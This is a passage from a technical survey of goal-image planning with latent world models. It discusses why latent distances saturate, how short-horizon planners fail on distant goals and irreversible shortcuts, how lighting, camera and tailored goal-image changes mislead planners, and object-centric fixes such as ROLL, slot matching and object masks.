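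You and colleagues mapped these dips by calculating the latent distance to a goal from each of 1,882 dot positions. For one goal, latent distance ranked positions within 12 pixels of it well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with shortest-path length. Over the whole maze, the correlation was −0.17. The three failures described earlier ended in areas of low latent distance: in a far corner of the starting room, against its far wall, and beside the doorway.

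### How far Singh's results go

Singh studied one environment, trained each model with one random seed, and tested planning on 50 episodes. The distant goals were also unusual. Recorded episodes last at most 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps ahead can come only from an episode in which the recorded agent ran out of time.

The evidence for the saturation itself is stronger. You et al. trained their own LeWorldModels and found that the median latent cost flattened beyond a short range on all four of the model's standard tasks.

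Singh also compared four sets of weights, using the 100-step goals.

| Weights | One-step prediction error | Rank correlation of latent with true distance | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early run by Singh | 0.829 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Another early run | not given | 0.85 | 66% |
| Singh's most accurate version | 0.116 | 0.45 | 26% |
| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 0.42 | 14% |

Success rates follow the same order as the rank correlations. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* also says that more accurate prediction went with lower success, but the table contradicts this, since the original authors' weights predict less accurately than Singh's best version and also reach fewer goals.

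The two early runs had errors in their data pipeline. For example, the predictor received only one of every five actions. Several settings changed between those runs and the later ones, so Singh could not tell which ones affected the distances.

### Why the distance may level off near 20

Singh does not explain the saturation, but LeWorldModel's training suggests a partial cause. Its anti-collapse term pushes the embedding's 192 entries to resemble independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 1. For two such embeddings x and y, drawn independently,

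E‖x − y‖² = 2 × 192 = 384

If the embeddings matched this Gaussian exactly, nearly all unrelated images would be about equally far apart. The squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 39, so the distance between most pairs would be within one unit of √384 ≈ 19.6. Singh's latent distances level off between 20 and 21.

Nearby images can still have similar embeddings, but latent distance grows quickly as the number of steps between them increases. Sakib and colleagues report that images five recorded steps apart in TwoRoom typically have a squared latent distance of 296, more than three-quarters of 384.

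You et al. suggest that the embeddings lie near a curved surface. This surface could be like a long thread packed into a small ball. Two points can be far apart along the thread, but the straight line between them can't be longer than the ball is wide. Such points can even touch, which would create the low-cost areas in TwoRoom.

Methods that draw the embeddings as two-dimensional maps using each embedding's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between map distance and physical distance. Two methods that don't use neighbourhoods made the rooms overlap, and their correlations were 0.52 and 0.32.

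The Gaussian term can't be the whole explanation. Singh's early runs used it too, yet their latent distances rose by 39% and 35% between 80 and 300 units. Latent distance also stops tracking distance to faraway goals in encoders trained without the term.

### A ranking test across encoders

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a lower latent distance means an image is closer to the goal. They used the agent's true positions to link recorded images into a graph, with each link, or hop, covering at most about five steps of movement. From an image a given number of hops from the goal, they took two neighbouring images, one closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether the closer one had the lower latent distance. Guessing would be right half the time.

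They compared LeWorldModel, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2 and raw pixels averaged down to 32 by 32.

| Maze | Correct one hop from the goal | Correct six hops away |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Medium | 85–98% | 52–65% |
| TwoRoom | 88–99% | 50–57% |

The ranges cover all six representations, so large-scale pretraining did not prevent the decline. Longer training also made little difference. In a larger maze, LeWorldModel was correct 55% of the time at six hops after one pass through the training data and 57% after ten, compared with 59% for raw pixels.

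The raw-pixel result resembles the flat region in the earlier puck example.

A version without a graph compared the next recorded image (five steps later) with the previous one (five steps earlier). In PointMaze-Medium, the later image was closer to the goal in latent space 98% of the time when the goal was 15 steps ahead, 66% at 30 steps, and 32% at 50 steps. At 50 steps, choosing the closer image would therefore mean going back about twice as often as going forward.

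That reversal may come partly from the walls. The route to a goal behind a wall often leads away from the goal at first, so even a perfect measure of straight-line distance would rank some moves incorrectly. Sakib and colleagues do not report how often this would happen.

Singh's table avoids this problem because it compares latent distance with straight-line distance. In TwoRoom, walls seem to explain only a small part of the failure. A planner that used the straight-line distance between decoded positions reached 88% of the 100-step goals, compared with 26% for latent distance.

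### How success falls with goal distance

Sakib and colleagues also ran LeWorldModel's planner with goals at different distances, allowing twice as many steps as the recorded agent had taken.

| Steps to the goal in the recording | TwoRoom | PointMaze-Medium | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | – | 89% |
| 50 | 54% | 50% | 41% |
| 75 | 31% | – | 21% |
| 100 | – | 25% | 17% |
| 150 | – | 13% | 5% |
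| 200 | – | 13% | – |

The number of recorded steps is a rough measure of distance because an agent can take many steps and end up close to where it began. You and colleagues grouped their TwoRoom tests by the length of the shortest path instead. Success fell from 99.8% in the nearest fifth to 7.6% in the farthest. In Reacher, where they grouped tests by the difference in joint angles, success fell from 99.6% to 60%.

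A decline like this doesn't prove that latent distance has saturated. On Push-T, the pusher's dominance over the block also lowers success.

In PointMaze-Medium, the planner mostly wandered. With goals 200 steps ahead, 48% of its decisions brought it closer, and its average progress through the middle of the maze was close to zero. Sakib and colleagues point out that an agent wandering at random needs on the order of D² decisions to cover D hops, while one making steady progress needs on the order of D. The goals were typically 34 hops away, and the agent had time for 16 decisions. A planner that looked four times as far ahead and tried more than three times as many candidates still reached just 28% of the goals.

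### Failure with an exact distance

Even an accurate distance can fail if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues studied this on Meta-World tasks by measuring what they call the plannable range.

They start from a moment in an expert demonstration and use the image from L control steps later as the target. They use the world model to predict the outcomes of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives, then rank them all by the planner's usual score. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which, on average, at most 10 of the 100 alternatives rank above the expert's steps.

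The range was five to ten steps across five pretrained encoders, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range, but imagining all the way to the target extended it to at least 20 steps.

The ranking reversed on one task, closing a drawer. With the target 20 steps ahead, about 75 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert under one predictor, and 95 did under another. When the predictors ran for 20 steps instead of five, no random sequence beat the expert.

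The same limit appeared in their test with the real simulator and true positions. With a five-step rollout, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. Saturation can't explain this drop because the test used no embeddings.

The planner greedily chooses whatever brings it closest to the target within its short rollout. This works only if every necessary detour fits inside the rollout. Suppose a robot has to fetch a block and move it 20 cm to a target spot. Its hand starts 5 cm from that spot, and in the goal state both the hand and the block are there. The score is the straight-line distance to the goal state, √(hand error² + block error²).

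| State | Hand error | Block error | Distance to the goal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 cm | 20 cm | 20.6 |
| Hand at the target spot, block untouched | 0 cm | 20 cm | 20.0 |
| Hand at the block | 20 cm | 20 cm | 28.3 |
| Hand and block at the target spot | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 |

A plan to fetch the block scores better than one that leaves it alone only after the robot has reached the block and carried it about 6 cm back. If the rollout ends before that, the planner moves the hand 5 cm to the target and stops.

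The result looks like arm dominance, even though the score weights the hand and block equally. So an arm in the right place beside an untouched object doesn't by itself show that the encoder is bad. The same problem affects any greedy objective based on physical closeness, because closeness doesn't measure how much work remains.

Longer rollouts help but don't remove every failure. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, extending the exact planner's rollout from five steps to 20 raised its success rate from 4% to 55%.

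### Shortcuts through irreversible events

A short-sighted planner can also take a shortcut that makes the goal impossible to reach. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, tested this in four small simulated environments. A hard push can tip over a cup, an agent can walk off a cliff, a box can get stuck against a wall (as in the game Sokoban), and a pole can fall over.

Hu compared LeWorldModel with two other ways of preventing collapse. All three used straight-line latent distance. The planner looked three steps ahead and replanned after every action. A trial failed if the agent ran out of time or caused an irreversible event.

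With goals three steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96–100% of trials. At the farthest goals, the three methods failed in 38–52% of cup trials and 41–76% of cliff trials, mostly because of irreversible events. Better predictions would hardly have helped, since LeWorldModel still failed in 54% of cup trials and 42% of cliff trials when the planner used the exact physics.

In another test, the direct path crossed the cliff, and the agent always took the action whose predicted embedding was closest to the goal's embedding. With LeWorldModel, the agent reached none of the goals and fell in 64% of runs. The encoder had placed the cells on either side of the edge close together in latent space. They look similar, but the agent can't move after it falls.

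Hu's alternative, Sense, trains an encoder using a distance that depends on direction:

d(x → y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

For each recorded state, the encoder learns to pick out, from a batch of candidates, a state that came later in the same recording. The fallen agent never returns to the safe part of the grid, so training makes the distance back from the fallen state large. The planner then minimises the distance to the goal plus the distance back.

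| Environment | Failures at the farthest goals with the three other methods | With Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | 41–76% | 1% |
| Box | 29–68% | 4% |
| Pole | 49–65% | 33% |

In the test with the cliff in the way, Sense reached 87% of the goals and never fell.

The round-trip distance equals the sum of absolute differences, Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|. Direction therefore affects planning only by changing what the encoder learns. Hu tested how much direction contributes by training another encoder in the same way but with a symmetric distance. With that encoder, 33% of cup trials and 7% of cliff trials at the farthest goals ended in an irreversible event, compared with none for Sense. For the pole, the rates were about the same, at 20% and 22%.

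These environments are much simpler than robot manipulation. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, the grids have 36 cells, and the training data comes from random actions that cover much of each environment.

### Which failures are false matches?

A flat distance doesn't produce a false match by itself, because it doesn't rank a bad outcome above a better one. If an agent wanders through states that all have a latent distance of about 20 from the goal image, it hasn't matched that image, and under a reasonable threshold its attempt would count as an ordinary failure.

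| Failure | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dot trapped in TwoRoom (You and colleagues) | False match | The dot stopped in places that scored better than most of the maze, although far from the goal |
| Falls from the cliff with exact physics (Hu) | False match | The planner scored images of real outcomes and chose a sequence that led to a fall |
| The 26 attempts that ended farther away (Singh) | Probably false matches | The pattern fits inversion, but Singh does not report the final latent distances |
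| Wandering in PointMaze-Medium (Sakib and colleagues) | Mostly failure to make progress | The agent's average progress through the middle of the maze was close to zero |
| Exact planner with targets 20 steps ahead (Alrasheed and colleagues) | Failure to make progress | The planner used true positions, so no embedding could mislead it |

The reversed ranking for closing a drawer is harder to classify. The scores came from predicted embeddings, so prediction errors may have contributed. The expert may also have needed a detour that looked worse after five steps. Encoding the real outcomes would distinguish a misleading latent distance from a bad prediction. Comparing the true positions in those outcomes would show whether the expert had temporarily moved away from the target.

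## Lighting, background and camera differences between the goal image and the scene

In most of the experiments so far, the goal image came from the same simulator as the camera view, and often from the same recording. But if a person photographs a table in the morning and starts the robot in the evening, the light will have changed, someone may have cleared away a mug, and the camera may have moved. Each change adds distance between the photo's embedding and the scene's, and the robot can't remove that distance by doing the task.

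### A slightly brighter photo

In the invented 84 by 84 image, a puck completely out of place adds 10 units of squared error and a misplaced arm adds 50. If the goal photo is brighter than the scene by 0.05 everywhere, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, each of the 7,056 pixels adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The total is 17.6 units, which is more than the misplaced puck adds.

Real differences can be smaller. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) found that new lighting shifted images from a set of houses by an average of 5.6 levels. A uniform shift of that size would add 3.4 units here, about a third of the puck's cost.

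The extra cost doesn't necessarily change what a planner does. Let x be the current image, g the goal photo as it would look in the current light, b the brightness difference and N the number of pixels. The squared error is

‖x − (g + b)‖² = ‖x − g‖² − 2b · Σ(xᵢ − gᵢ) + N·b²

The last term is the 17.6 units, which are the same for every action. The middle term depends on the total brightness of the current image, which doesn't change while the arm and puck move around a plain table in full view. So the cost of every action rises by the same amount.

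| | Same light | Brighter goal photo |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and puck both match | 0 | 17.6 |
| Only the arm matches | 10 | 27.6 |
| Only the puck matches | 50 | 67.6 |
| Neither matches | 60 | 77.6 |

A planner that ranks outcomes by squared pixel error makes the same choices in both columns unless an action changes the total brightness. If a dark arm of 100 pixels leaves the picture, the middle term lowers the error by 5 units, so actions that hide the arm rank slightly better with the brighter photo.

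A success threshold is more sensitive to lighting changes. With a threshold of 5, even a perfect result fails under the new light. Raising the threshold to 20 fixes that, but when the light matches the goal image, an attempt that aligns the arm without touching the puck then counts as a success.

The offset can also change the best policy when the reward uses distance rather than squared distance. In the earlier hurdle calculation, delivering the puck was the better plan. If we add 17.6 to each squared distance before taking the square root, the other plan gets the lower, and therefore better, score.

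| Plan on the hurdle task | Total penalty, same light | Total penalty, brighter photo |
|---|---|---|
| Align the arm and leave the puck | 339 | 543 |
| Deliver the puck, then return the arm | 222 | 550 |

Because of the square root, a given improvement reduces the distance less when the total is already large. With the arm in place, correcting the puck used to reduce the distance by 3.2, but now reduces it by only 1.1, which is no longer enough to justify the long trip around the wall. On the open table, where the trip is shorter, delivering the puck is still better, at 490 against 543.

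### Differences the agent can trade against the object

Some differences make the wrong outcome score best, even with squared pixel error. Suppose the camera has moved since the goal photo was taken, and everything now appears 10 pixels further right. The photo shows the puck in column 30, but a puck on its target now appears in column 40. Pushing it to column 30 matches the photo but misses the target. On a plain table, the agent can also move the arm to where it appears in the photo, which brings the error to zero with the puck still off target.

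Clutter can have a similar effect. Suppose the goal photo shows a black mug that is no longer on the table. The mug is 0.6 darker than the table, and the puck is 0.5 darker. The puck can cover 20 of the pixels where the mug was, and the rest of the mug adds the same error whatever the agent does.

| Where the puck ends up | Cost at the mug's 20 pixels | Cost at the puck's target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
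| On its target | 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Where the mug stood | 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 | 20 × 0.5² = 5 | 5.2 |

The agent matches the goal image's embedding most closely by leaving the puck where the mug used to be. A dark shadow in the goal image would create the same incentive.

With an encoder, even a uniform change in brightness can alter the ranking. Suppose one entry of the embedding rises by 1 for every 10 cm the puck moves to the right, and by 0.5 when the light is brighter. If the goal photo is the brighter image, that entry matches best when the puck is 5 cm to the right of its target. In a nonlinear encoder, the size and direction of this error can vary with the scene, so subtracting the error measured in one scene may not correct it in another.

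The size of a pixel difference poorly predicts its effect on success. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, new lighting and a new sky shifted the images' colours by similar amounts, 5.6 and 5.4 levels, but affected success differently. The lighting acted like a simple brightness change, while the sky also changed the colour balance.

### Earlier tests without goal images

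Much of the research on visual robustness concerns policies trained with an ordinary task reward. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) trained such policies on six simulated tasks, then changed the colours, background or camera position while keeping the physics the same. Each change had a strength between 0 and 1.

The best methods lost half their score when colour changes reached a strength of 0.6, camera changes 0.2, and background changes less than 0.1. At a camera strength of 0.2, the view can swing by up to 18 degrees and the camera can sit anywhere from 10% closer to 30% farther away. Combining the changes lowered scores more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Training with the changes helped with backgrounds and camera positions but hardly helped with colours.

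These policies had no goal image, so all the damage came through the current camera view. An agent with a goal photo has the same problem, and its target can also be wrong.

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They trained 240 VAE encoders and 11,520 policies that reached for or pushed a cube with a robot finger. Many of the policies still worked with new colours, a new object shape and even on the real robot. But the pushing policies received the target as coordinates, which don't change with the lighting.

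In *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022) collected 14,000 images of a real robot arm moving among nine positions while a television played and lamps flashed nearby. A classifier could identify the arm's position almost perfectly from their learned representation. This tested only whether position could be read out from the representation, and earlier sections described several cases in which information could be read out well but embedding distance was still a poor measure.

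In that experiment, the researchers trained an autoencoder that described each image with eight discrete codes. Changing one code turned a lamp orange in the redrawn image, and changing another made the arm point left. In their maze experiments, they rewarded the agent for the fraction of codes that matched the goal. If the same reward were used on the robot images, a lamp of the wrong colour could lower it by an eighth of the maximum whatever the robot did, as much as an arm pointing the wrong way.

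Lighting is still a problem for policies on real robots. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained policies that follow written instructions and tested them on three tasks with 12 trials each. With their own encoder, average success fell from 81% to 51% when they added a lamp, to 43% when they dimmed the light, and to 53% when they put two extra objects on the table. With an older encoder, MVP, the extra lamp cut success from 52% to 6%.

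### Goal-image planners in changed scenes

Planners that use goal images are also sensitive to appearance. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of Push-T at a time and measured the success of three planners. PLDM, like LeWorldModel, learns its encoder and predictor together.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
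| Pusher's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The starting rates are low because the episodes came from a random policy. On expert episodes, the same planners succeeded in 78–94% of attempts. DINO-WM's success rate fell less than the others' in this test, but it also started lower.

LeWorldModel kept working on white and green backgrounds and failed on most others. White is the usual background, and green is the colour of a fixed marker in the training images. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background. We can't tell from these success rates how much of the failure comes from a mismatch between the goal image and the scene, because an unfamiliar colour can disrupt the encoder and predictor even when it appears in both.

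In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) rendered three states of a maze against three backgrounds and encoded the images with DINOv2. Along the direction in which the embeddings varied most, images of the same state were far apart if their backgrounds differed. A goal photo would therefore seem distant from a scene in the right state if the backgrounds didn't match. In planning tests, background changes reduced DINO-WM's success in the maze by 10% to 40% of its usual level.

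Added objects also hurt performance. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports that DINO-WM's predictions became much worse when a box, a kettle and a pot appeared in the scene. In *CF-JEPA* (2026), two moving or static distractors reduced LeWorldModel's success rate to below 10% on Push-T and Reacher.

*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) found that training planners on scenes with distractors did not reliably restore their performance. The paper's own model, which selects what to encode based on the task, kept 84% of its normal success at the highest distractor level, compared with 42% for the other models.

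### Changing only the goal image

The clearest test of a mismatch comes from an accident in *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026), where the renderer for Reacher, a two-jointed arm, drew the floor's checker pattern in a slightly different place from the training images. In LeWorldModel's latent space, this shift alone moved the image of a state by a squared distance of 223, more than the 193 produced by moving the arm 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). Using the shifted image as the goal reduced success from 56% to 27–30%.

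They also made changes to the goal image that were tailored to the encoder and too small for a person to see. On Push-T, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels cut success from 87% to 32%. In the invented 84 by 84 image, a change of that size would add at most 1.7 units, a tenth of what the brightness shift added. Random noise caused no such drop in success, even at twice the size. The next table compares tailored changes with random noise when both are limited to 8 levels per pixel.

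| Task | Original goal image | Tailored change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 21.3% | 87.7% |
| TwoRoom | 86.0% | 30.0% | 87.2% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 26.0% | 60.4% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.2% | 70.8% |

The cube task was affected least, partly because the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of episodes. On Push-T, the block ended nearer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes, so many of these failures were false matches in which the planner competently pursued the altered goal. LeWorldModel's anomaly check can't detect these false matches because it compares predicted camera views with real ones and doesn't use the goal image.

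These figures describe a worst case, because ordinary changes in lighting aren't tailored to an encoder. But the floor pattern wasn't tailored to one either, and it halved the success rate.

Bhosikar and colleagues also found that in Push-T, moving the block by one pixel shifted LeWorldModel's embedding about three times as far as moving the pusher by one pixel. This fits the argument about pixel counts, since the block is larger, but it complicates the earlier account, in which the pusher seemed to affect the embedding more. However, the block's effect levels off, and a 32-pixel move already produces 88% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes. When the block is far from its goal, pushing it a little closer may barely change the planner's cost, while moving the pusher still can. That would explain why the planner often places the pusher correctly but not the block.

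### Which remedies help when the photo differs?

**Augmentation** means training on copies of the images with altered colours or backgrounds. Toso and colleagues recoloured 40% of DINO-WM's training data for the maze. The average drop in success across five visual changes fell from 21.5% to 7.8%, although the harshest background still reduced success by 22%.

This version of augmentation can't bring a mismatched photo's embedding closer to the scene's, because DINO-WM's encoder is frozen and only the predictor learns from the new data. Each training sequence also had a single background, so the predictor wasn't trained to turn one background into another.

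Using augmentation to train the encoder is more promising. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder to give lightly and heavily altered copies of an image similar embeddings, and trained the predictor to be consistent across them too. On simulated manipulation tasks with unfamiliar visual changes, the average return rose from 40 to 132. On a second set of tasks, heavily altering all the training images without the rest of the method achieved only 48% of the full method's performance. Handling a mismatched goal photo also requires an encoder that gives the same state the same embedding in any light, but these agents learned from a task reward and had no goal photos.

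**Latents that ignore appearance** are another option. Toso and colleagues added a small encoder on top of DINOv2 and trained it to place two states close together when their predicted next states are close. In the maze, the planner's average success did not drop under the visual changes. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, it lost 8% of its success compared with DINO-WM's 48%, though it started from a lower success rate (36% against 48%). Their theoretical analysis covers the mismatched case, where the goal stays fixed and the starting scene's appearance varies, but it assumes that the learned distances are already nearly right.

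*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a latent to predict the reward and the next latent, with little capacity for anything else. The resulting agent achieved the highest average return on the Distracting Control Suite. The method needs a reward that doesn't depend on the background. If the reward is itself the distance to a goal photo, the photo's lighting affects the reward, so training encourages the latent to keep information about lighting.

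*AdaJEPA* (2026) **adapts the model while the robot runs**, which helped under blur, noise and lighting changes. The updates reduce the error in predicting what the camera sees next. That error doesn't depend on the goal photo, so reducing it won't necessarily bring the photo's embedding closer to the scene's.

**Context-conditioned encoders** separate a scene's appearance from what happens in it. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) added one to RIG. The encoder represents the first image of each episode as context, so the rest of the code can describe what changes during the episode. This suits a robot that works at a different table in every episode, as long as the goal photo shows the same table in the same light. If the photo was taken on another day, the encoder can represent the difference in light as a change the robot should bring about.

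The user might solve this by photographing the table both before and after arranging it. The encoder would use the "before" photo as the context for the goal image and would still use the robot's first image as the context for its camera view. The agent would then compare only the codes for what changed. This would work only if the encoder gives the same change the same code in both lights, and if the table starts in the same arrangement for the user and the robot.

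## Encoders and costs that score only the object

Methods that separate a scene's context from what changes still leave the arm in the comparison, because the arm moves throughout the episode. Other methods remove the arm, so the distance depends only on the object.

### ROLL: subtracting the robot and the background

Wang and colleagues built ROLL, a version of Skew-Fit whose reward depends only on the object. ROLL isolates the object in the image without knowing in advance what the object looks like.

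1. The robot moves at random over an empty table while the camera takes 2,000 pictures. A statistical model learns which values each pixel normally takes, and anything outside that range counts as foreground. Only the robot moves, so the foreground is the robot.
2. A second network learns to recognise the robot, using those foreground pixels as labels.
3. Someone puts an object on the table. The background model removes the table, the network removes the robot, and the object remains.
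4. A beta-VAE encodes the cut-out image. The reward is the negative squared distance between this embedding and that of the cut-out goal image.

The goal and the reward leave out the arm, but the policy still receives an embedding of the whole scene because it needs the arm's position.

The method used slightly more advance knowledge than this suggests, because the robot-recognising network worked better when its training images included pasted-in objects, and Wang and colleagues chose shapes similar to the test objects. ROLL also needs a fixed background. If someone switches on a lamp, parts of the table may look different enough that ROLL counts them as part of the object.

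### Keeping track of a hidden puck

When the arm covers the puck, the cut-out image is blank wherever the puck is. ROLL therefore passes the embeddings through an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier frames.

One training loss asks the LSTM to reproduce the object encoder's output for the current frame. With that loss alone, it could learn to copy a blank. A second loss, the matching loss, takes a recorded sequence of T frames and erases part of the puck in frame t:

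L = 1/(T − t + 1) · Σ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖², summed over frames i = t to T

Here zᵢ is the LSTM's output for the original sequence and zᵢ* is its output for the altered one. To make the two outputs agree, the LSTM has to infer the puck's position from earlier frames.

To test how well the model could locate a hidden puck, Wang and colleagues erased 85% of the puck's pixels in one frame, then found the unaltered frame with the closest embedding. A smaller distance between its positions in the two frames means the model located the puck more accurately.

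| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| LSTM with matching loss | about 1 cm |
| LSTM without matching loss | 2.2 cm |
| Object encoder without an LSTM | 3.1 cm |

The puck disappeared for only one frame, so the previous frame gave a good estimate. An arm that covers the puck for several seconds would be a harder test.

The ROLL paper also tests the method with parts removed on the Hurdle-Top task, where the arm often hides the puck on the best route. Without the matching loss, the policy learned more slowly and its results varied widely. Without the LSTM as well, it learned very poorly. When a whole-scene encoder replaced the object encoder but the LSTM and matching loss stayed, the policy learned nothing, so memory alone was not enough. Part of that last difference may again come from the object encoder's more varied training images.

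An LSTM can't help with a puck hidden in the goal photo, because a single photo has no earlier frames.

### One goal per object

ROLL's cut-out image contains every object on the table without separating them. In the same year, Andrii Zadaianchuk and colleagues introduced SMORL, which sets a separate goal for each object. Its encoder splits an image into objects and represents each by its appearance and location.

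During training, SMORL picks one object and a target location, and the reward depends on that object's distance from the target. At test time, it splits the goal image into one goal per object and pursues them in turn. It outperformed RIG and Skew-Fit at rearranging objects in simulation. The policy only has to learn to move one object at a time, but moving the second can knock the first out of place.

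### Slots, and why they need matching

Many current systems separate objects with a slot encoder, which describes an image with a small, fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers. The slots compete for the image's patches, and training requires a decoder to rebuild the patch features from the slots. Ideally, one slot describes the arm, another the cube and a third the background.

In the earlier patch example, the arm filled ten patches and the puck one, so the arm had ten times the weight. With slots, the arm and the puck each contribute one term to the distance, regardless of how large they look.

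But the slots may come out in a different order for the goal image. Suppose each slot holds only a position. In the current image, slot 1 holds the puck's position, 30, and slot 2 holds the arm's, 80. The goal image shows the same scene, but slot 1 holds the arm's position and slot 2 holds the puck's. Comparing slot by slot gives an average squared distance of (50² + 50²)/2 = 2,500, even though the scenes are identical.

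The usual fix is to try all pairings of predicted slots with goal slots and use the cheapest:

C = min over π of (1/K) · Σ ‖ẑₖ − z_π(k)‖²

where K is the number of slots, ẑₖ is a predicted slot and z_π(k) is the goal slot paired with it. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. In the example, it pairs puck with puck and the cost falls to zero.

Matching can also pair slots with the wrong objects. Suppose the puck is at 30 and should be at 80, while the arm is at 80 and should be at 30. If slots held only positions, the algorithm would match the puck with the goal's arm and the arm with the goal's puck, because both distances would be zero. Real slots also describe appearance. If the arm and puck differ by A in appearance, the squared distance per slot is A² for the wrong pairing and 50² for the right one, so the algorithm pairs them correctly only if A is greater than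 50.

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used this matching to plan on Push-T in *Causal-JEPA*. They also hid some objects' recent history while training their model, C-JEPA, so its predictor had to infer those objects' motion from what the other objects did.

| Model | Numbers per frame | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7% |
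| Slots with a predictor that infers all future slots together | 768 | 76.0% |
| C-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Slots alone made planning much worse, and C-JEPA's training recovered most of the lost performance. The main benefit was speed. Planning 50 episodes took 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM on the same hardware.

### Does a cleaner separation of objects help?

C-JEPA's encoder split some objects across several slots and mixed others with the background. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an encoder that keeps each object in the same slot over time, so they could compare slots without first matching them.

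With no other aids, planning succeeded in 84.7% of Push-T attempts with the new encoder and 74.7% with the old one. The researchers also tested planning with versions of the new encoder saved at different points in training. Success rose with a standard score of how well the slots separated objects (correlation 0.96), then levelled off. Later versions may have improved in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that separation caused the gain.

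The same study casts doubt on C-JEPA's explanation for its success. With the old encoder, hiding one object during training raised success from 73% to 85% when the model also received the pusher's position and speed readings. Without those readings, hiding an object lowered success from 75% to 52%. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that the model was relying on the readings rather than learning how objects interact.

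On the cube task, slot quality predicted planning success poorly. The score mostly reflected the robot arm, which is large and easy to separate, rather than the cube. An encoder chosen by that score could therefore represent the cube badly.

The new encoder also put the arm and its shadow in a single slot. That does little harm if the cube has its own slot, as it did here, but it shows that slots don't always match the things a person would name.

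### Leaving the arm's slot out of the cost

Both studies include every slot in the cost, so matching the arm to the goal image still lowers it. WorldDP, from *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (Goswami, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), drops the robot and background slots and scores only the objects.

Goswami and colleagues first had to make sure that the objects had their own slots. Small cubes cover few patches, and the encoder often merged them into the robot or the background. To prevent this, they trained the encoder with outlines from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model. A patch counted as part of an object if the object covered more than 15% of the patch.

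WorldDP's planner chooses a series of intermediate states, and a separate policy carries out the movements between them. The table shows WorldDP's success at rearranging three cubes with each cost function.

| Cost | At least one cube placed | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image embedding | 74% | 26% | 3% |
| Object slots only | 93% | 71% | 29% |

The one-cube column is less informative because some cubes start near their targets. Part of the gain may also come from planning for one cube at a time, which a whole-image cost doesn't support as naturally.

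On another task, the robot had to press a button to unlock a drawer or window and then move it. The object cost succeeded in 20% of attempts and the whole-image cost in 17%, a difference within the variation between runs. Drawers and windows are larger than cubes, so a whole-image cost should track them better, much as Skew-Fit's reward worked for doors.

WorldDP's initial search takes up to two minutes. With a single cube, WorldDP succeeded in 71% of attempts, while a policy trained directly to reach goal images succeeded in 98%.

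### Object masks as goals and rewards

A user can also point out the object directly. *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy a mask, a black-and-white image in which only the target object's pixels are white. A detector redraws the mask at every step. The policy receives no image of the finished task, so its goal input specifies which object to approach but not where to put it.

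The mask can also supply the reward. If it covers a fraction m of the image, the reward is

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10m)) − 1

A mask covering 1% of the image earns a reward of 0.05, one covering 10% earns 0.46, and one covering half earns 0.99. The formula boosts the reward for small masks so that the robot gets a useful signal while it is still far away. In the reaching tests, the agent also lost 1 point per step. Because the mask reward is always below 1, the agent had a net loss on every step it spent waiting beside the object.

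This reward needs a camera mounted on the robot. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the object then looks larger as the robot approaches. From a fixed camera, the mask's size would be a poor measure of the distance between hand and object.

In simulation, policies that received masks reached the target in 99.9% of trials, even with objects they had never seen, while policies that received a close-up photo of the target learned poorly. The simulator supplied those masks, and the experiment used true distance as the reward. In a separate test, the mask-size reward worked about as well.

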